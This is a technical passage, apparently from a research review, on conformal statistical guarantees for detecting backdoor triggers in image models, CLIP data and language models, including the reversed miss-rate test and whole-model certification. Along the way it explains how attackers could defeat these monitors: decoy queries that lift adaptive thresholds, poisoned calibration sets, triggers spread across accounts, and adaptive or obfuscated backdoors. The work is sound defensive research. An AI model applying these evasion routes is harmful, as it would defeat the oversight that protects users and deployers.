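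The method needs few trusted examples. In one test on CIFAR-10, the class-based version had an AUROC of 0.988 with a reference set of 50. Undetected triggered examples in the reference set do more harm than a small set does, because triggered queries then resemble some of the trusted examples. With 5% contamination, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.88.

### The cost of 1,000 perturbed models

Each query has to pass through hundreds or thousands of altered versions of the model. On one H100, a high-end data-centre GPU, this took about 12 seconds per query for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the latent-space scores on Gemma. A service with 100,000 queries a day would need about 14 H100s for Gemma or 30 for Llama, just for detection. The image classifier took 0.12 seconds per query. Using 250 altered versions reduced this to about 0.015 seconds,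 with nearly the same accuracy.

Keenan and colleagues suggest saving computation by screening all queries with a latent-space score and running functional attribution only on the suspicious ones. But functional attribution is most useful for triggered queries that look clean in the latent space, and this screen would miss many of them. For the contextual trigger, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.55. If its scores are normal with equal spread and it flags the top 20% of clean queries, it flags only about 25% of triggered ones, so functional attribution never examines the other 75%.

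### An attacker who targets the new score

Keenan and colleagues call functional attribution invariant to obfuscation, but they did not test it against a backdoor trained to evade it. Their obfuscated model was trained to evade only a Mahalanobis score on activations. Xian and colleagues (with M-attack) and Min and colleagues (with LCF) tried attacks aimed at their own detectors, and both found that detection got worse. Until someone does the same for functional attribution, its AUROC of 1.00 on the obfuscated model shows only that a model can evade the Mahalanobis score without evading functional attribution.

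A defender can set a conformal threshold on this score as on any other. The defender must then split the trusted data into three parts, one for the training steps, one for the reference set and one for calibration. The calibration examples and the queries must pass through the same perturbed models so that both are scored the same way. For a 1% target, the calibration part again needs at least 299 examples, close to the 313 that Keenan and colleagues used as their whole reference set for language models.

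The detection rate at that threshold could be much lower than the AUROC suggests. Under the same normal assumption, an AUROC of 0.98, as for the contextual trigger, corresponds to catching about 72% of triggered queries at 1% false alarms and 43% at 0.1%. The total variation limit also applies to the loss traces of clean and triggered queries. If an attacker made those traces match, the detector would flag triggered queries no more often than clean ones, though its false alarm bound would still hold.

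## What happens to the guarantee in deployment?

The bound on false alarms assumes that clean queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the validation examples, and that those examples are clean. Both assumptions can fail, because traffic changes and triggered examples can get into the validation set. Even when the bound holds, some users can get many false alarms as long as others get few, and nearly all flags can be false because triggered queries are rare.

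### When clean traffic drifts

Suppose a defender calibrates a detector on an assistant's English prompts, and the operator then opens the service in a second language. Write P for the distribution of clean queries at calibration and Q for their distribution now. Because the threshold is fixed, the false alarm rate can rise by at most the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q:

false alarm rate under Q ≤ false alarm rate under P + TV(P, Q).

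*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same bound for conformal prediction, with missed labels in place of false alarms. Real drift can come close to this bound. If prompts in the new language make up 20% of traffic and all of them score above the threshold, a 5% false alarm rate becomes 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%, just under the bound of 25%. Milder drift raises the rate less. If clean scores are normally distributed and all rise by half a standard deviation, a 5% rate becomes 12.6% and a 1% rate becomes 3.4%, although the TV between the old and new scores is about 0.20.

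Estimating TV without knowing the two densities is impractical, as the same paper notes. But a detector with a single score flags every query that scores above some threshold λ, so only the largest gap between the two distribution functions of the scores matters, which is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) notes that this distance is often much smaller than TV and generally gives tighter bounds. A defender can estimate it from two samples of clean scores, but only roughly. Two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution can easily differ by 5 or 6 percentage points, as much as an entire 5% target, so the estimate is more useful as a warning than as a correction.

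A simpler warning sign is a rise in the share of queries that the detector flags. When attacks are rare, this share is close to the false alarm rate. If a detector calibrated for a 1% false alarm rate starts flagging 3% of traffic, either clean queries have drifted or someone is sending many triggered ones. The defender has to inspect the flagged queries to find out which.

### Recalibrating and reweighting

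The most direct remedy is to collect new examples, check that they are clean, and set the threshold again. With the binomial rule and δ = 0.05, a 1% target requires at least 299 new examples each time. A defender who recalibrates every month on a new sample has up to a 46% chance that the bound fails in at least one month of the year. Keeping that yearly chance to 5% means using δ = 0.05/12, which raises the minimum to 546 examples a month.

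Weighted conformal methods keep the old examples but change how much each one counts. Let w(x) be the density of Q at x divided by the density of P. The weighted p-value of a query X is

p = (w(X) + total weight of the examples scoring at least as high as X) / (w(X) + total weight of all examples).

If the weights are exact, a clean query from Q has p ≤ α with probability at most α, averaged over validation sets. Suppose 900 of 1,000 validation prompts are English and 100 are French, but traffic is 60% English and 40% French. Each English example gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67, and each French example gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4.

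The 100 French examples now carry 40% of the weight, so the result depends more on chance. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which falls from 1,000 to 500. *Beyond Validity* warns that this figure is only a diagnostic, because a detector depends especially on the weights of the highest-scoring examples. The smallest possible p-value is now 0.0007 for an English prompt and 0.004 for a French one.

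Reweighting cannot help with kinds of queries that the validation distribution P never produces. If P contains no French prompts, there are none to weight. The defender must also know or estimate w. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that general shifts are hard to estimate and the method is practical mainly when the shift has a simple structure, such as a change in the mix of languages.

Estimating w from live traffic can let an attacker evade the test, because the defender cannot tell which live queries are clean. Suppose triggered queries fall in a region that holds 0.1% of clean validation queries, and the attacker sends enough of them that the region holds 6% of current traffic. The estimated weight there is 6%/0.1%, or 60. With 1,000 validation examples, the p-value of a query in that region is then at least 60/1,060, or 5.7%, so a 5% test never flags it.

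A cruder option is to choose the weights in advance, for example by giving recent examples more weight than old ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the error rate then exceeds α by at most a weighted average of distances, one for each example. Each is the TV distance between the data and the same data with that example and the query swapped. If the distance is 0.20 for each of last year's examples and 0.02 for each of this month's, and the two groups are the same size, equal weights allow the error rate to exceed α by up to 11 percentage points. Giving this month's examples 90% of the weight lowers that limit to 3.8 points. This method needs no density ratio, but the defender doesn't know the distances and so can't compute the limit.

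### Thresholds that follow the traffic

An adaptive threshold changes after every query. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the rule for prediction sets as

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α),

where q_t is the threshold at step t, η is a step size and err_t is 1 if the method made an error and 0 otherwise. After an error the threshold rises by η(1 − α), and after a correct result it falls by ηα. If scores lie between 0 and B and η is constant, the average error over T steps differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses.

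That result carries over badly to backdoor detection. In forecasting, the true value later shows whether the prediction set missed it, but a defender does not automatically learn whether a flagged query was clean. If the rule counts every flag as an error, the same proof shows that the share of all queries flagged approaches α. If 5% of queries are triggered and α is 1%, the detector can flag at most about one in five triggered queries in the long run, however high their scores are.

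An attacker can also raise the threshold with decoys, which are strange queries without the trigger. Suppose the threshold is 10, triggered queries score 12, η is 0.1 and α is 1%. Each flagged decoy raises the threshold by 0.099, so 21 decoys in quick succession lift it above 12, and the triggered query is not flagged. Each unflagged query lowers the threshold by only 0.001, so undoing the decoys' effect takes about 2,080 of them, or half an hour on a service with 100,000 queries a day. Having an analyst label every flag doesn't solve this, because a decoy contains no trigger and is therefore a false alarm.

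*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies a similar adversary, who watches a model that keeps learning and chooses each poisoned example in response. Its robustness certificates assume that each incoming example is poisoned with a fixed probability. An attacker who can open many accounts may be able to raise that probability.

Even without an attacker, a constant step size makes the threshold unstable. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that, for independent data from one distribution, the error probability swings between values near 0 and near 1 infinitely often. Step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate let the threshold settle, but it then adapts more slowly to later drift. A defender can limit the damage from decoys by capping how far the threshold may rise above its level on trusted data, but the long-run guarantee no longer applies once the threshold reaches the cap.

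### Triggered examples in the validation set

Recalibrating on live traffic carries a related risk, because triggered queries can end up among the new validation examples. If they score high, as the detector is designed to make them, they raise the threshold, so the detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

With 1,000 validation examples and a target false alarm rate of 5%, an ordinary conformal test uses the 951st lowest score as its threshold. If 30 of the examples are triggered and score above all the clean ones, only 19 clean scores lie above the threshold instead of 49, and the average false alarm rate drops from 5% to 2.1%. Detection falls most when the share of triggered examples exceeds the target rate. With 50 triggered examples and a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth highest score, which belongs to a triggered example. A new triggered query has to outscore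 41 of the 50 triggered examples to be flagged, so even a score that separates the two groups perfectly catches only about 20% of triggered queries.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version. Let n₀ be the number of clean examples in the reference set, n₁ the number of outliers, and F₁ the expected share of those outliers that score at or below the threshold. Then

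false alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F₁).

If F₁ is below 1 − α, contamination lowers the false-alarm rate below α. For the 30 triggered examples, F₁ is 0 and the formula gives 2.1%, which matches the count. If the outliers score low instead, the false-alarm rate can rise, but only slightly, since the bound is 5.15% even when F₁ = 1. A few mislabelled examples in the calibration set therefore cannot raise false alarms by much. The main risk is that the test will miss triggered queries.

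*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for particle physics and says that the conformal method "fails safe". Losing some sensitivity is the safer error for a physicist, whose worst outcome is announcing a particle that isn't there, but for a backdoor defender it means missed attacks. The paper adds that the protection can fail if the contamination is adversarial or also enters the data used to train the score. Triggered examples may then look normal.

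Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on images, using a score computed from ResNet18's latent features. The normal examples came from CIFAR-10. The outliers came from six other image datasets and contained no triggers. For a 1% target, the table gives false alarm rates and detection relative to the contaminated reference set, averaged over the six datasets.

| Treatment of the reference set | False alarms, 1% contaminated | False alarms, 5% contaminated | Relative detection, 1% contaminated | Relative detection, 5% contaminated |
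|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed (ideal) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |
| Highest scores removed unchecked | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Top 50 checked, outliers removed | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| 50 random examples checked, clean ones kept | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With 5% contamination, the detector found only about half as many outliers as it would have with a clean reference set. Deleting the highest scores breaks the false alarm bound, because some of them belong to clean examples and the threshold ends up too low. Keeping only a small checked sample also fails, because with at most 50 examples no p-value can be as low as 1%.

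In Label-Trim, the method Bashari and colleagues recommend, a person checks the 50 highest-scoring examples and removes only the confirmed outliers. They prove that the false alarm rate will be at most slightly above the target α if the number of checks is no more than α(n + 1), where n is the number of examples, and any remaining outliers mostly score high. For 1,000 examples, this allows 50 checks at a 5% target but only 10 at 1%. In an experiment that exceeded this limit, they saw no inflation in the false alarm rate.

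For backdoors, the person checking has to recognise triggered examples. A yellow square is easy to see, but a person can't see an invisible pattern and has no reason to suspect an ordinary red car. Comparing the model's output with the correct answer can help, since a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign is suspicious whatever the trigger looks like. This fails when the output the attacker wants is also the correct one for that example.

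A defender who cannot check the calibration examples can plan for the worst case. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) computes how far an attacker can move the threshold by altering up to k calibration examples. For a detector, k triggered examples can raise the threshold by at most k ranks, so the defender can lower it by k ranks in advance. With 1,000 examples and k = 10, this correction increases the false alarm rate by up to one percentage point. That may be acceptable when the target rate is 5%, but it can double a target rate of 1%.

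### Who gets the false alarms?

A detector can meet a 5% false-alarm target overall while flagging 30% of clean queries from a tenth of its users and about 2.2% from the rest. On a service with 100,000 clean queries a day, the smaller group sends 10,000 of them and receives 3,000 of the 5,000 false alarms. This can easily happen to people who write in a less common language, because their queries lie further from the mean of the clean data.

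The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The detector computes a query's p-value using only validation examples from the same group. If the data are exchangeable, Angelopoulos and colleagues' theorem bounds the error rate at α within every group. The defender can group queries by anything they can determine from the query, such as its language, the customer who sent it or the class the model predicts.

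Grouping by predicted class suits backdoors with a fixed target label, because the detector compares triggered images with clean images that received the same label. But each class needs its own examples. The ordinary conformal bound requires about 1/α examples per group. The stronger guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires at least 59 per group for a 5% false positive target, or 299 for a 1% target. For the 43 classes of GTSRB, that comes to 2,537 or 12,857 examples, far more than Xian and colleagues' default of 1,000. For all 43 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, a 5% target requires 132 examples per class, or 5,676 in total. Rare groups are the hardest to cover, since a random sample needs about 5,900 queries to include 59 from a group that accounts for 1% of them.

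Giving two groups the same false alarm rate can make backdoors harder to detect in one group than in the other. Suppose each group's clean scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the minority's average is 1.5 higher than the majority's. Triggered queries from either group average 3 above the majority's clean mean, which is only 1.5 above the minority's.

| | Clean majority flagged | Clean minority flagged | Triggered, sent as majority | Triggered, sent as minority |
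|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 2.2% | 30% | 84% | 84% |
| One threshold per group | 5% | 5% | 91% | 44% |

An attacker who can choose the group, for instance by writing in the minority's language, will choose the one with the higher threshold. A better score for that group would reduce this problem, but calibration alone cannot.

If the defender doesn't know which groups matter, they can run a stricter test on everyone. A group that sends at least a tenth of the clean queries cannot have a false alarm rate more than ten times the overall rate, so an overall target of 0.5% keeps every such group at or below 5%. The stricter test needs 598 validation examples at δ = 0.05, and it lowers the detection rate for all users. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the equivalent method for prediction intervals trivial, but prove that no method can do much better when the guarantee must cover every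 group above a given size.

### One triggered query in 10,000

Suppose a service receives one million queries, of which 100 carry the trigger, and its detector has a 1% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate. It flags 90 triggered queries and 1% of the 999,900 clean ones, which is 9,999. The precision, or share of flags that are correct, is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

About one flag in 112 is correct, even though the detector has met its false alarm target. Triggered queries are 89 times as common among flagged queries as in the traffic overall, but they are so rare in the traffic that nearly all flags are still false alarms.

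Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged query. If a person spends two minutes on each of the 10,089 flagged queries, the review takes about 336 hours. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) lists alert fatigue and loss of trust among the harms of false positives, and says the right α depends on the consequences of acting on a flag. An automatic second check would be faster. Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution takes 12 seconds per query for Gemma 2 2B, so checking every flagged query would take about 34 hours of GPU time, compared with 139 days for the full million.

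Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers the detection rate. For half the flags to be correct at a 90% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or 90 clean queries in the million. The ordinary conformal test needs more than 11,000 validation examples to reach that level, and the guarantee for the defender's own validation set needs about 33,000. At that false alarm rate, if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.99, the detection rate would fall to about 32%, and only 32 of the 122 flags would be correct.

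### Controlling the share of false flags

A defender who reviews logs in batches can try to directly control the share of flags that are wrong. Let R be the number of flagged queries and V the number of those that are clean. The false discovery proportion is V/R, or 0 if there are no flags, and its expected value is the false discovery rate (FDR).

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of m queries and a target α:

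1. Compute all m p-values and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k queries with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such k.

With ten queries and α = 10%, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.036 and 0.038 and the rest are above 0.1, the procedure flags four queries, because the fourth p-value meets its cut-off of 0.04, even though the third misses its cut-off of 0.03. Among m queries, at most about m × t clean ones should have p-values below t. With k flags, the cut-off is t = αk/m, so at most about αk of the flagged queries should be clean, which is a fraction α of the flags.

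Conformal p-values complicate this because they all depend on the same validation set. If its scores happen to be low, every query's p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values have a particular kind of positive dependence, in which a larger p-value for one clean query makes larger p-values for the others more likely. By an earlier theorem, Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the FDR under this dependence, keeping it at or below α times the share of clean queries in the batch. This bound holds on average over validation sets, and it assumes independent clean queries and scores without ties.

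The same dependence invalidates Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch contains any unusual queries. It sums −2 ln p over the m queries and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. The correlation between any two clean queries' terms is only 1/(n + 2), but the sum includes so many pairs that its variance grows by a factor of about 1 + m/n. With three times as many test queries as validation examples, Bates and colleagues find that a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm on 20.5% of entirely clean batches. For the worst tenth of validation sets, the rate is at least about 72%. They also give a corrected test that is valid for large samples.

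Benjamini–Hochberg controls false flags, but it may flag nothing. With 1,000 validation examples, no p-value can be below 1/1,001. At a 10% target over 10,000 queries, the cut-off for the k-th smallest p-value is k/100,000, which first reaches 1/1,001 at k = 100. The procedure therefore flags either no queries or at least 100. To flag exactly 100, it needs all of them to score above every validation example. About ten clean queries will do so by chance, so about 90 triggered queries must do so too. If one query in 10,000 is triggered, the batch will contain about one, which is usually too few for the procedure to flag anything. To flag a single query, the defender would need at least 99,999 validation examples, and the query would have to score above all of them.

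*Beyond Validity* shows that this limit is abrupt. With 1,000 validation examples, 1,000 queries and a 10% target, a perfect score finds all the outliers if there are ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if there are five. A realistic score does worse, and its results depend heavily on luck. At an AUROC of 0.99 and with ten outliers, the procedure found at least one in only 13% of simulated batches. With 20 outliers, it found 43% of them on average, but less than 10% with the unluckiest tenth of validation sets and more than 70% with the luckiest tenth.

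The procedure is also less likely to flag a single triggered query when heavy traffic makes the batch larger. In another of these simulations, it flagged a lone outlier 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 and 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250, although the outlier's p-value was the same in both.

Stronger guarantees make an empty result even more likely. In one simulation, 31% of validation sets of 1,000 examples gave an FDR above the 10% target. Simes-adjusted p-values at δ = 0.1 reduced that share to at most 2%, but the average proportion of outliers detected fell from 56% to 0.1%. With 5,000 examples, the proportion was 48% with adjusted p-values and 61% with ordinary ones.

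### Choosing the threshold after looking

The FDR is an average, so the share of false flags in one batch (the false discovery proportion) can be much higher than the target. The guarantee also fails if the defender sees too few flags at a 5% target and then tries 10%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* addresses both problems with an upper bound on the false discovery proportion that holds at every threshold simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ.

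The method uses the fact that, without ties, the joint distribution of clean p-values doesn't depend on the data or the score. The defender can simulate it by drawing n + m uniform random numbers and ranking the last m among the first n. From many simulations they construct a curve G(t) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of clean p-values at or below t never exceeds G(t) for any t. In its simplest form, the bound on the false discovery proportion is then

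m · G(t) / number of queries with p ≤ t,

or 1 if that is smaller. A defender can look at the whole curve, pick a threshold and state, for example, that with 95% confidence at most a fifth of the flags are false. The method makes no score better, so when triggered queries are very rare the bound may be close to 1 at every threshold. It then at least tells the defender that the flags are poor evidence of an attack.

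### Watching a stream of queries

Batch procedures suit log reviews, but a live service has to respond as queries arrive. If an attacker sends several triggered queries in a row, a detector can combine their p-values. For a clean query, −ln p averages about 1, and the mean over ten clean queries exceeds 1.88 only about 1% of the time. Ten triggered queries with p-values of 0.1 have a mean of 2.3, so a test on the mean can flag them together, although a 5% test would flag none of them individually.

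*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* uses such a rule, called Persist-3, to recognise new kinds of jailbreak among attack prompts. For each known type of attack, the rule computes a conformal p-value for every prompt from a Mahalanobis score on the model's latent representation, then averages −ln p over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm when even the best-matching type's average is above the threshold for three steps in a row. In the main comparison, Persist-3 detected 46% of new attack sources, while a rule that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Persist-3's advantage is that prompts from before a change stop affecting it after 12 new ones.

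The p-value guarantee covers one prompt at a time. The paper points out that reusing the same calibration set along the stream gives no bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. With a window of ten and 1,000 validation examples, the dependence between p-values that invalidates Fisher's test barely affects any single window, but a validation set that is unrepresentative by chance shifts the p-values in every window in the same direction. Persist-3 therefore sets its threshold by testing it on whole streams from known sources, and a backdoor defender would need long stretches of verified clean traffic to do the same. The rule also needs triggered queries to arrive close together. An attacker who sends only one, or spreads them over many accounts and days, leaves no run of low p-values to detect.

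## Can a conformal test limit missed attacks instead of false alarms?

A conformal test can limit missed attacks if the defender has examples of the attack. The rank argument works for any kind of reference example, so the defender can take "this example is poisoned" as the null hypothesis and calibrate on poisoned examples. An example then passes as clean only if it looks unusual among the poisoned ones. This bounds the miss rate (the share of poisoned examples that pass) but not the false alarm rate.

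The defender scores how different a new example is from the poisoned examples, computes the usual conformal p-value with the poisoned examples as the reference set, and declares the new example clean when p ≤ ε. If the new example is poisoned and exchangeable with the reference set, the test declares it clean with probability at most ε. A 5% limit again needs at least 19 reference examples, but now they must be poisoned.

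*Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies detectors of prompt injection, gives a reason to measure misses separately. A common check compares a detector's predicted probabilities with the outcomes, pooled over all inputs. The paper proves that the result of this check cannot bound the risk of confident misses, because attacks are so rare that harmless inputs dominate the pool.

Limiting misses can cause many false alarms. In the earlier illustration, where triggered scores lie two standard deviations above clean ones, limiting false alarms to 5% misses 36% of triggered queries, while limiting misses to 5% flags 36% of clean queries. A busy service could not accept that many false alarms, but someone cleaning a training set might, since discarding a harmless example does little damage when millions remain.

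### Filtering image–caption pairs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used the reversed test in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* to clean training data for CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images to place each image near its caption in a shared vector space. The attacker adds a trigger to some images and replaces their captions with sentences about a target object, by default a banana. A model trained on this data then places any image with the trigger near "banana".

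Their detector, CASCADE, needs no clean validation set. It works in two stages, the first covering steps 1 to 3:

1. Compute vectors x for the image and t for its caption with a pretrained CLIP model. A network taken from an image-captioning system also predicts, from the image alone, a caption vector t̂.
2. Compute the consistency score Δ = |cos(x, t̂) − cos(x, t)|, where cos is the cosine similarity. A deer captioned as a banana gets a large Δ.
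3. Fit a mixture of three normal distributions to all the Δ values. Accept a pair as clean if it belongs to the lowest of the three with probability above 0.8, and put the 100 pairs with the largest Δ into a poisoned reference set.
4. Score each remaining caption by one minus its average cosine similarity to the 100 reference captions. Score each reference caption against the other 99.
5. Compute the p-value and accept the pair as clean if p ≤ ε.

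The second stage relies on the attacker's captions being similar. They come from a few templates about one object, so they form a tight cluster, while ordinary captions are scattered around it.

Chen and colleagues tested nine attacks on CC3M, a collection of about 3.3 million image–caption pairs from the web, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. CASCADE's average AUROC was 0.987. With the threshold loose enough to catch every poisoned pair, it flagged 5.8% of clean pairs on average, compared with 7.9% for the next-best method, DAO, and 45.8% for a filter that uses only image–caption similarity. DAO did better on two attacks, BadNets and BadCLIP.

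CASCADE's lowest AUROCs were 0.936 on BadCLIP and 0.945 on LC. Both attacks weaken the mismatch between image and caption that the first stage uses to detect attacks. BadCLIP optimises its trigger in the shared space, and LC, a label-consistent attack, puts its trigger on images that already fit the target.

Filtering did little harm to the model, whose accuracy on ImageNet averaged 58.2%, compared with 59.7% after training on clean data alone. It cut the attacks' average success rate from 80.4% to 0.1%. Chen and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who know how it works. These attackers vary the wording of the captions and optimise the trigger so that images resemble the target. Against them, the AUROC fell to between 0.939 and 0.958, and the attacks succeeded 8% to 11% of the time after filtering.

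### Are the most suspicious pairs typical?

The 5.8% figure doesn't test the conformal guarantee, because it comes from the threshold that just catches the hardest poisoned pair. A defender could find that threshold only by knowing which pairs are poisoned. At CASCADE's own thresholds, detection on five attacks ranged from 98.2% to 100%. Chen and colleagues don't state the ε behind these figures, so we can't compare the misses with a bound.

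The guarantee requires a poisoned pair under test to be exchangeable with the reference pairs. But CASCADE picks the pairs with the largest mismatches in the dataset as references, so the remaining poisoned pairs have smaller mismatches. Their captions may differ too, because Δ depends on the caption. If their scores shifted by half a standard deviation, a nominal 5% miss rate would rise to 12.6%, the same increase as for false alarms when clean traffic drifts.

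Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the top 100 does not give independent draws, and call exchangeability an idealised condition. They defend the selection by reporting that 92% to 98% of the reference pairs were truly poisoned. These figures cover eight of the nine attacks and leave out LC, where the selection is most doubtful. They also don't show that the reference set is representative, because even a set made up entirely of poisoned pairs can differ from the other poisoned pairs.

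Clean pairs in the reference set mostly cause false alarms. For WaNet, eight of the 100 reference pairs were clean. At ε = 5%, a candidate passes only if at most four reference captions score as high as it does. If the eight clean captions resemble clean captions in general, an ordinary clean pair fails this test 44% of the time. To keep most of the clean data, the defender has to set ε above the share of clean pairs in the reference set, which raises the limit on missed attacks.

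CASCADE's scoring also has a smaller flaw, because it compares a candidate with all 100 reference captions but leaves the candidate out when it scores those captions. This is the ordinary jackknife, which has no general guarantee even for independent examples. The error should be small with 100 captions, and adding the candidate to each comparison would remove it with almost no extra computation.

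The first stage creates a larger gap because it accepts pairs as clean without any conformal test. If it accepts 10% of the poisoned pairs and the second stage passes 5% of the rest, the total miss rate is 14.5%. Poisoned pairs do get through the first stage. Models trained only on the pairs it accepted still had attack success rates of 89% for BadCLIP and 37% for LC.

After both stages, these success rates were below 1%. This is puzzling because the second stage of the published algorithm only adds pairs to the accepted set. Either the many added clean pairs diluted the poison, or the code differs from the algorithm. If it was dilution, the low success rates don't mean that few poisoned pairs passed.

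A defender could get a sounder bound on missed attacks by drawing pairs at random, having people find the poisoned ones, and testing the remaining pairs against those. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 3,800 random pairs contain 19 poisoned ones on average, which is enough for a 5% limit. People would easily notice a deer captioned as a banana, but they would probably miss an LC pair because its caption is correct.

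### Why the reversed test rarely works on queries

According to Chen and colleagues, CASCADE does not readily extend to inference. An image sent to a deployed model usually has no caption to check. More fundamentally, a defender who buys a finished model never sees the training set, which contains the poisoned examples.

Collecting triggered queries from live traffic is slow. If one query in 10,000 contains the trigger, finding 19 means checking about 190,000 queries, and a person may not recognise the trigger. Using the queries that an existing detector flags would be quicker but would repeat CASCADE's problem, because those triggered queries are the easiest to catch.

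The defender could also plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and calibrate the test on that copy. The bound on missed attacks would then hold for the defender's own trigger, but an attacker's trigger may produce quite different scores. The classifier that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on one known backdoor transferred only partly to others.

The reversed test becomes practical once the defender discovers the real trigger, perhaps after an incident. They can then add the trigger to as many clean inputs as they like and calibrate the test on the results. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search would detect it better. The test is more useful for a trigger such as a writing style, which no search can match exactly.

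### Testing a whole model

Conformal tests can also check models for backdoors. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a "certified backdoor detector" for image classifiers, which is unrelated to CBD-SCM despite the shared abbreviation. Its null hypothesis is that the model is clean, so its conformal bound limits false alarms. It also gives a condition under which the detector is guaranteed to catch an attack.

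Xiang and colleagues argue that a practical trigger has to survive noise, so the model must assign most images close to a triggered image to the target class. If the trigger is also small, the original image is close to the triggered one, and the model will assign some noisy copies of the original to the target class too.

The detector takes one image from each of the K classes and makes 1,024 copies of each image, adding random noise to every copy. For each image, it records the share of noisy copies that the model puts in each class, then averages each class's share over the K images. The largest average is the model's score, called the local dominant probability.

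With four classes and moderate noise, a clean model assigns nearly all copies to their own class, so its score is about 1/4. If a backdoor moves 40% of the copies of the three other images into the target class, and all copies of the target-class image stay there, the score rises to (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

To learn which scores are normal, the defender uses their own clean images to train clean "shadow models" with the same architecture as the suspect model. Xiang and colleagues trained 100 for most datasets, using 5,000 images. The p-value is the number of shadow models that score at least as high as the suspect, divided by one more than the total number of shadow models.

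This formula omits the usual +1. At a 5% target, the average false alarm rate is therefore 5.9% with 100 shadow models and 9.1% with ten, if the suspect is exchangeable with them. The false alarm theorem in *CBD* accounts for this excess and replaces exchangeability with a weaker assumption, that clean suspects tend to score no higher than shadow models. Xiang and colleagues expect this assumption to hold because shadow models train on less data, and the score distributions they report on four datasets are consistent with it.

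For the same reason, a few shadow models score very high, which makes the threshold too strict. An optional adjustment discards the highest scores before calibration. Discarding the top fifth raises detection, but it also raises the guaranteed limit on the average false alarm rate from about 6% to about 25%.

### When is detection certain?

Let Δ now be the size of the trigger, measured as the length of the change it makes to the pixel values. Let π be its robustness, the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that the model assigns to the target class. For both, the theorem takes the worst case over the K images. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and S the threshold from the shadow models. The detector is certain to flag the model if

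Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(S)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof moves the centre of the noise from the triggered image back to the original, a distance of at most Δ. However the target region is shaped, it still captures at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of the noisy copies. This holds for every one of the K images, so the model's score is at least that high, and the condition says that this lower limit exceeds S.

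With σ = 1 and S = 0.4, the condition covers triggers up to size 1.9 at π = 0.95, but only up to 0.5 at π = 0.6. The condition describes which attacks cannot escape detection, but a defender can't check it on a suspect model because that requires the trigger.

Xiang and colleagues measured how many attacks meet this condition, using 50 random triggers per dataset. The table gives the share of backdoored models caught and, in brackets, the share certain to be caught. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

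| Dataset | Trigger size up to 0.75 | Clean models flagged | Trigger size 0.75 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% (98%) | 0% | 100% (68%) |
| SVHN | 100% (84%) | 0% | 100% (76%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% (98%) | 6% | 100% (100%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72% (40%) | 10% | 84% (28%) |

These are the best results across many noise levels and adjustments, and a defender could not pick those settings by comparing detection rates. Another test used three common triggers and a noise level set from the shadow models alone. Without the adjustment, the detector caught 77% of backdoored models on average and flagged no clean ones. BadNets patches change a few pixels by a large amount, and the condition covered only 5% of them on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Discarding a fifth of the shadow scores raised average detection to 89%, but the detector then flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 models.

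An attacker can evade the detector by making the trigger large or fragile. The detector cannot catch WaNet, an image-warping attack, because WaNet's trigger does not survive noise. Xiang and colleagues reply that such attacks are easy to disable. When they added noise to each input many times and took a majority vote, WaNet's success rate dropped quickly with little loss of clean accuracy. Their reply is fair if the defender uses this method alongside the detector.

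### Clean models from a different recipe

Calibrating on models works only if the clean reference models resemble the clean models a defender will later test. This condition failed for the detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), which measures how strongly fine-tuning changed a language model's response to each word fragment. Its threshold is the highest score among held-out clean models. The detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, with scores 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

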